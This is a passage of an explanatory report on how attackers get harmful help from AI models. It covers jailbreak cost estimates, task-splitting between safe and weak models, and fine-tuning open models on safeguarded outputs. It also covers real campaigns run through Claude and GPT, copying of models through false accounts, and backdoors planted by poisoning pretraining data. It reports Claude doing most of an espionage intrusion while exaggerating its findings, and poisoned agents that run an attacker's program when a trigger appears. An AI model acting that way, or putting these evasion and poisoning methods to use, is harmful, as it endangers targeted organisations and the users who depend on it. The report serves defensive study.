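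The $14,200 is a lower bound rather than a measured cost, because the researchers found no jailbreak. They calculate what a search would cost if three in 1,000 combinations worked, which is about the highest success rate that remains plausible after 1,000 failures. If a universal jailbreak exists within the toolkit, they are 95 per cent confident that finding one would cost at least this much on average, though a lucky attacker could pay less. The paper gives the same bound wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure can't show which of those defences is stronger. A larger test that also found nothing would raise the bound even if the models stayed the same.

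*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a $58 attack that worked on Grok in every area tested, but in the paper the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The graders may be part of the reason. A human check of 600 responses found that they had missed about 24 per cent of true successes overall and 33 per cent in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would register on about 48, short of the 54 needed to count as universal. The biology rate comes from only 60 successful responses, and the graders probably miss fewer answers when a jailbreak works very well. They did pass the ten on Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of a recorded biology jailbreak is weaker evidence for Grok and Gemini than the other results are.

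The same problem is less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. The human check included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review the checkers found no successful jailbreaks among them.

The graders looked for specific, usable detail but did not check whether it was correct. A jailbreak can make a model less competent, which would protect the public even when the safeguards fail, but the loss of competence may be very small. In OpenAI's tests with blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6 per cent of a set of hacking tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0 per cent under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found.

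FAR.AI's formula also leaves out account bans. On Grok, where 63 of 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker would try about 16 on average before finding one. Testing each on eight requests and then confirming the one that worked would take more than 200 requests for help with weapons or hacking. If each request carried a 1 per cent risk of a ban, an account would have about an 11 per cent chance of lasting through them all. A company with a weak classifier could therefore still make this search expensive by watching accounts closely.

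### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Version 1.0 requires a model's safeguards to stop known or easily discovered versions of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with hacking or with weapons in the four other areas. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer could meet it, because the necessary defences are public and other companies already use them.

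They recommend using several such defences at once. A developer can monitor the model's reasoning before it answers, which may reveal a harmful plan even if the final answer is in code. It can also use probes on the model's internal activity and filter inputs and outputs based on the whole conversation. In addition, it can train the model to put the company's instructions ahead of a user's, and test jailbreaks in combination as well as singly.

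The researchers treat failing the standard as evidence that a model lacks protections its competitors already have, but they caution that a model can pass and still be insecure. Version 1.0 leaves out all attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because they cost too much to run across the whole test. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The automated attacks that AISI reported in February are of this type.

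A fixed list of attacks also gives developers something to train against. KataGo became almost immune to particular ring attacks while remaining vulnerable to slightly different ones, and a chatbot could similarly meet the standard by resisting only the listed attacks. FAR.AI plans to update the list, which would help. Cunningham and colleagues also thank FAR.AI, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for attacking earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may have had more chance than some competitors to prepare for FAR.AI's methods. That would be a legitimate way to improve a defence, but it would make the result a less reliable guide to how well the defence resists attacks from elsewhere.

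### Expert hours

AISI has measured the same problem in working time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red team, compares how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
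| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The team broke every model it tried. Davies calls time a rough measure, and the first comparison mixes two kinds of effort. The ten-minute success used a public attack that the team already knew, so that figure is close to the time needed to carry out a known attack. The seven hours presumably included finding an attack that worked. Neither figure counts the two years the team had spent learning how to break models.

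Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate spending on safeguards. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, with capability accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation. His view is also supported by the fact that the same model took five hours to break on biology, where the company had concentrated its effort, but ten minutes on other topics.

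FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but later results from AISI look worse for OpenAI. AISI's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking with GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each one before the model's launch on 9 July, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. By contrast, FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on the same model the following week produced no universal jailbreaks.

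The two results are compatible. FAR.AI did not revise its attacks when they failed. AISI's experts could read the reasoning of the model that decides what to block, knew the exact wording of its policy and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker has none of this information, and OpenAI doesn't report how long the experts would have needed without it. AISI also tested before OpenAI had finished its repairs.

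Expert time may be cheaper than random search. At an assumed $200 an hour, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for GPT-5.6 Sol. That bound applies only to random search through one toolkit. The scarce resource for an attacker on the strongest models is probably skill, which is hard to price by the hour.

OpenAI spent far more. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would cost about $700,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10 per cent of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. Four private testing organisations also attacked the system for over a month. Despite these efforts, AISI's experts, who had extra access, could still find jailbreaks in hours.

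### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. If the attacker is willing to use any of several models, the relevant price is the lowest:

price to the attacker = min(price of model 1, price of model 2, …)

An attacker who chooses the easiest model to break would pay $58 by FAR.AI's simple average, even if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the safety of the whole industry depends greatly on its weakest widely available model. The industry is like Hirshleifer's sea wall, with each company responsible for one stretch.

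FAR.AI responded to refusals in its own test as an attacker would, though for a legitimate purpose. It wrote the harmful requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Timm and colleagues explain that it also used downloadable models to rate the requests because the companies' closed models often refused.

The formula should include only models that are good enough for the task. Many models can write a routine piece of malicious code, but only one or two may offer the best available hacking ability. A strong safeguard on the leading model raises the price for someone who needs that ability, until another company's model or a downloadable model catches up. AISI found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone who has a model's weights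 can remove its safeguards altogether, so a safeguard on a closed model may protect against misuse of a given level of ability for only some months.

Changing models also has drawbacks for the attacker. Each failed attempt leaves a record with another company, and according to FAR.AI, the attacker may give up or attract attention before finding a weak model. The leaderboard shows that attackers would benefit from switching, but it doesn't track real attackers, so it can't show how many switch.

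### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. In the month before the release, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending the model a short message every minute, lost access at 6:59 that evening, Pacific time. The model returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

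A reported jailbreak led to the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* also attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak.

According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 jailbreak achieved little. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, even the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 for this purpose, and such a result would score zero for capability gain on the Jailbreak Rating Framework.

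Anthropic says the technique only got through requests in its classifiers' safety margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders can test its claim about the other models. It also reports that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The attack achieved little, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the Amazon researchers worked on it, so it may not have been low-effort.

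The response was far larger than any damage the jailbreak could have done. Customers everywhere lost the model for two and a half weeks. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to selected organisations for defensive work, also went offline, and some US organisations regained access only after the government approved it on 26 June. Anthropic spent the period reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the jailbreak still affected honest users after the model returned.

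Mack's account of small wars predicts this pattern, in which a weak attack matters because of the reaction it provokes. The Amazon researchers were not trying to provoke one, and most of the harm came from the government's order rather than Anthropic's own decisions. But a hostile group could seek the same result, and would need only a jailbreak that looked alarming, even if it gave no one a new ability.

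When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

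## Misuse that never breaks a safeguard

An attacker needs a jailbreak only when the guarded model has to produce something it would refuse. Many harmful projects consist mostly of ordinary work, such as writing a program or sorting files, and the harmful part may be short and easy. If the attacker does that part elsewhere, the guarded model receives only acceptable requests and a safeguard classifier has nothing to block.

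### Dividing a task between two models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this idea with pairs of models. The strong model in each pair nearly always refused harmful requests. The weak one, which anyone could download, usually complied but often did the work badly. In their threat model, the attacker never has to trick the strong model. At each step, the attacker uses all the earlier answers to choose a model and write a prompt, stopping when an output meets the goal or the turns run out.

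The main experiment concerned programs with a deliberate security flaw, which someone might contribute to a shared software project and exploit later. It used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, or 300 cases. The strong model wrote a sound program from a request that did not mention the flaw, and the weak model then added the flaw.

When a task was hard for a person to divide in this way, the weak model invented similar but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The researchers tried this on hacking scripts and on tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician, though GPT-4 simulated the users. They also made explicit images by having one model draw an innocent scene and another edit it.

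The table shows some of the results. Where the researchers tested a model alone both with a single prompt and with the task split into steps, the table shows the better result.

| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
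| Hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

Splitting the task achieved little by itself. Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3.3 per cent of the time when it did both halves, so nearly all of the gain came from Claude's better programming. Pairing Llama 2 70B with Claude produced the largest gain in the code experiment. Mistral 7B already succeeded about a quarter of the time, and adding Claude roughly doubled its rate. The improvement for Mixtral 8x7B was so small that it could be due to chance.

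The exact percentages deserve some caution because GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, and Claude 3 Opus invented the programming problems. In the image test, the researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which method had produced each one, so those results don't depend on GPT-4's judgement. The researchers made little effort to jailbreak the strong models and accept that a good jailbreak might have worked better on some tasks.

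The models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both kinds of model improved. But combining the two is useful only until a downloadable model can do the whole job.

### Training an open model on harmless answers

With Jones and colleagues' method, the attacker has to return to the strong model for every new task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) removed that need in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They collected a strong model's answers to thousands of harmless questions in a field close to the harmful one. They then took an open model that no longer refused anything and fine-tuned it on those answers, which means they continued its training on a small set of new examples. An attacker could then run the open model privately, where no company would see the requests.

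The researchers tested the result on the eight chemical-weapons tasks that Sharma and colleagues had used for Constitutional Classifiers. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

share of gap recovered = (*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

*W* is the open model's score before the training, *F* is its score afterwards, and *S* is the strong model's score with its safeguards bypassed. If the scores were 1, 2.2 and 4, the training would have recovered 1.2/3, or 40 per cent, of the gap between *W* and *S*.

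The share was 38.8 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B as the open model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong one. Training on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus raised it to 71.1 per cent, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The release of a better guarded model therefore made the same open model more dangerous. Training on textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or made the results worse, so the attacker gained something from the strong model that was not easily available elsewhere.

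Scoring was difficult because one mistake can make a whole procedure useless. Sharma and colleagues had counted technical keywords, a method that put the share recovered at 61.5 per cent. Kaunismaa and colleagues preferred to have another model compare each answer with reference answers, part by part. This agreed with human specialists 88 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the keyword count and 72 per cent for choosing the longer answer, but it still missed about half of the errors the researchers planted. The 38.8 per cent is a share of a difference in scores and doesn't show that anyone could follow the instructions successfully.

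Safeguards reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a separate comparison, training on harmless answers recovered 33.7 per cent of the gap, about a third less than the 50.9 per cent recovered by training on openly harmful ones. The improvement from using Claude 4 Opus was larger than that reduction.

The paper gives no total cost. The main training set contained 9.7 million tokens, which would cost about $146 at an assumed $15 per million. The attacker would also have to rent processors and know how to train a large model. About 5,000 harmless questions would attract far less attention than the 660,000 queries, many of them blocked, that AISI sent to Anthropic's classifiers.

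### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

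The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

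Dividing the work was not enough. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They used this story to get past Claude's training to avoid harm, which is also a safeguard, so GTG-1002 is only partly a case of misuse that leaves the safeguards intact.

By Anthropic's account, the group had ample resources and professional coordination, but it chose to rely mostly on free security tools and wrote its own software mainly to connect them to Claude. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. At its busiest, the operation sent several requests a second, and the sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's monitoring.

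Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier. Outsiders can check little of this account. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026), Anthropic released no technical indicators (traces that help other defenders recognise an attack), and independent researchers disputed its account for that reason.

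### The intrusions into Mexican government systems

The attacker in the Mexican case left a much fuller record. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's conversations with Claude among publicly accessible material online. Gambit concluded that the attacker had broken into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and taken data including 195 million taxpayer records.

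Check Point Research counts 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands. It describes a single operator, as does TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies*, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports a small group. The number of victims is also uncertain. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations and a water utility, but several of the supposed victims dispute the account. The tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, and the electoral institute said it had identified none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026). Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention.

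This attacker did break a safeguard. Anthropic told reporters that the user kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked, which took about 40 minutes, according to Live Science. The attacker had first claimed to be looking for flaws for a reward. Claude objected when told to delete logs, because an honest tester would have no reason to hide. Even after the jailbreak, Claude refused some requests.

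The attacker's use of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is a better example of misuse that breaks no safeguard. The attacker passed data from 305 servers through the model and got back 2,597 reports on what the servers contained. Businesses commonly use chatbots to summarise files, and stolen files may show no sign of the theft. OpenAI says its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. This is compatible with Gambit's account if the requests for reports did not look like such attempts.

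The attacker probably had little money and few staff, but nobody has established how skilled they were. *AI in the Breach* reports that most of the more than 350 files Dragos examined were malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos also found that the AI had identified an industrial control network near the water utility's systems without any prompt about such networks. This suggests that the models supplied some expertise that the attacker lacked or had not thought to use.

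In October 2026 The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reported AI-assisted thefts from four Ukrainian organisations. The same month, the security firm Straiker alleged that a criminal group had combined Claude, Grok and the Chinese model Kimi in an operation aimed at more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). If the allegation is right, criminals already use several companies' models together, though this doesn't show that they give the harmless work to one and the harmful work to another.

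### Mass copying through false accounts

Companies can use the fine-tuning method on a far larger scale to build competing products. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accuses three Chinese AI developers of doing it to Claude without permission:

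| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities copied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, programming |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools |

The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many. The prompts also looked ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It became suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

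Claude had no reason to refuse such requests, but Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

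These were well-funded companies, and 16 million exchanges took considerable organisation. The method was cheap only compared with developing the same abilities independently. The harm is also less direct than in the two hacking campaigns. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so others could use it for weapons or hacking.

Anthropic competes with all three developers and supports the US export controls that it believes copying undermines. OpenAI, which has the same commercial interest, has given Anthropic's claims some support. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security.

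### Why a single request is not enough evidence

A classifier that is given one request can use only what that request contains. If a student and an attacker send the same question, the classifier has to treat them alike, so blocking half of the attackers who ask it also means blocking half of the students. More training can't solve this, because the difference is in what the sender will do with the answer, perhaps with a second model on a private computer.

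A series of requests can reveal more than a single request. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. Each independent request of that kind then doubles the odds that the account belongs to an attacker.

| Such requests from one account | Chance that it belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% |
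| 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 91% |

Together, the twenty requests in the series are good evidence of misuse, even though no single request is. The attacker can keep this evidence from accumulating by sending each request from a different account. The probability of misuse then stays at 0.002 per cent for each account unless the company links the accounts.

The calculation is too favourable to the company in one respect. A professional security tester may send the same series of requests as an intruder, so requests after the first few do little to distinguish the two. GTG-1002's operators exploited this resemblance by posing as testers.

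### Monitoring across accounts and checking identities

A company needs information beyond the text of the requests to link accounts. Anthropic identified the copying campaigns partly from internet addresses, and in DeepSeek's case from shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and now shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. This could help in cases like the Mexican one, where the attacker used two companies' models and each company could see only the requests to its own.

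Monitoring is most useful against attackers who must use the guarded model heavily. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests at its peak and the copying campaigns sent millions, which gave Anthropic patterns to find. The fine-tuning attack needs only a few thousand questions, though they all concern one narrow subject. In Jones and colleagues' code experiment, the strong model received one ordinary programming question per case, so monitoring would not distinguish the attacker from other programmers.

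Detection can also come too late. In the Mexican case, Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, and by then the attacker had taken the data.

Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. If a check added $100 to the price of each account, 24,000 accounts would cost an extra $2.4 million, which a large AI developer could probably afford. A lone attacker who needed one account would pay only $100. The checks help more by giving the company that runs them a name to ban or report to the police, but an attacker can avoid this by using a stolen identity, as the men in the Shanghai tax fraud did.

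These measures also burden honest customers. To link accounts, a company has to keep and analyse more information about people who have done nothing wrong. Identity checks exclude people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators of false accounts exploited those routes most often. Students, researchers and small companies now have to prove more before they get access. But a lack of identity checks can also hurt customers, as it did when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone.

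Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that companies could reserve some scientific abilities for vetted users, and that developers of open models could test before release how much training on another model's answers would add. They consider neither approach perfect. Stricter filtering burdens honest users more. A demonstration system guarded by Constitutional Classifiers refused 99.92 per cent of the researchers' harmless chemistry questions. They then found other harmless questions that it would answer, and training on those answers recovered 49.0 per cent of the gap, compared with 47.2 per cent for answers from an unguarded model. They conclude that a company relying on filtering alone would have to block material that looks entirely innocent to stop the attack.

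## Corrupting a large model with a few hundred documents

An attacker who poisons training data does not need an account with the company or have to send requests to its model, so bans, identity checks and safeguard classifiers do not prevent the attack. The company collects the attacker's text itself. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous quantity of text, most of it from public web pages. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests from much smaller sets of selected examples. Nobody could read all the pretraining text, and almost anyone can add to it, as the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out.

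### How a stranger's text reaches a dataset

Many text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public collection of copied web pages. Developers extract the plain text and remove pages that are repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Many sites let visitors comment or edit, so a page often contains text that its owner did not write.

Maintainers of large image datasets usually publish a list of web addresses with captions, which avoids the storage costs and copyright problems of distributing the pictures. Each user then downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later.

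Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two cheap ways to exploit these arrangements. One is to buy expired domains. When the owner of a web address stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images.

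The researchers bought expired domains from ten datasets and served an error message instead of poisoned pictures. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made the resulting model mislabel a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

The other method is to time malicious edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia took on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict when it would reach an article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reversed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an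 attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves and expected blocks and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain method, and found none.

### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, larger models are safer because developers train them on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poison. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published a test of the assumption.

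In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor: the model would write normally until a trigger appeared, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then produce gibberish. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

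To test the models, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured the perplexity of what each model wrote next. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the writing had visibly degraded. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's chart of the 250-document runs shows the weakest effect, an increase of about 240, on the smallest model.

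Each standard run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training text was therefore

420,000 / (20 × number of parameters)

which shrinks as the model grows. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the share had to stay at the level that worked on the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
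|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

Earlier experiments poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 poisoned documents to corrupt the largest model, but 250 were enough. Training a larger model on more text therefore gives attackers more places to plant poisoned documents without increasing the number they need.

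Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution of the poisoned documents. This can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Another reason may be that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so extra clean text contains little that contradicts what the model has learned about it.

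The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

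### What the experiment did not establish

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result. An attacker could put the trigger on a web page to make the page unreadable to chatbots, but could not steal anything that way. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training. The fine-tuning test did produce harmful answers, but that attack requires access to a company's fine-tuning data, which is much harder to reach than the open web.

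The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters. If a model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would be about 0.000003 per cent of the text, nearly 60 times smaller than the smallest share tested. The trend may continue that far, but nobody has shown that it does.

Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

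The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their chosen text included, rather than producing enough of it. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### Getting comments past the filters

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an attacker's comments on other people's websites would get through filters like those developers use. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers inserted the comments into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl and ran the copies through such filters.

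About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments. Extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted text, and 5.5 per cent of what remained passed the filters. The chance of success for a page chosen at random is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 surviving comments would have to try about 190,000 pages. But most of those pages have no comments. If the attacker chose only pages with comments, and the next crawl covered all of them, about 6,300 comments would be enough, and software can post that many.

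Both figures are probably too low. The calculation treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, although many sites require an account or delete spam. The test comments also averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough to plant the same backdoor.

Whether poisoned text reaches a model's training data depends on both its route and its content. Online advertisements failed as a route because the crawler does not save their text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish, the kind of poison that worked reliably in 2025, but preserved about two thirds of false claims.

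The researchers then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models' outputs then favoured the same company, but clean post-training weakened the effect, especially in larger models. About 40 per cent of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15 per cent at 709 million.

### Harmful behaviour that survives later training

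A newer experiment gave contrary evidence on whether backdoors persist. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models and then trained them as agents that can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website when it encountered the trigger. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

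The researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset and kept the post-training clean. They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the company name "Anthropic", so a user's own request could set it off. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

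| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training hardly affected the file-path backdoor in the largest model. The rate of at least one success in 32 tries was 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. The latter figure could mean an average success rate as low as 8 per cent per try, which would still be dangerous in an agent that works all day for many users. Normal testing would not have revealed the problem, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

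Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example as a note about a software update, produced the results in the table. Sample conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger achieved only 3.2 per cent with file paths on the largest model. The prose documents were more effective, and they also look less suspicious to a filter.

But this attack took far more than a few hundred documents: at 0.1 per cent, the poison came to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts in 32 tries. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in 2025. A harmful action therefore seems much harder to plant than gibberish, although the result comes from one training run and the researchers did not try the more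 effective trigger with 2,500 documents.

Clean training does sometimes remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trigger planted during fine-tuning made a model answer harmful requests, until a later round of clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used the same preference data, but their backdoor survived, possibly because the data directly corrects a model that answers harmful requests but contains nothing about downloading programs. If so, post-training protects mainly against misbehaviour that the developer thought to cover in the training data.

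### Testing for a hidden trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger cannot try every possible string. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner searches for the trigger by exploiting models' tendency to memorise training text. It gets the model to produce text, looks for recurring fragments and tests them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. A sample of 13 clean models is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent.

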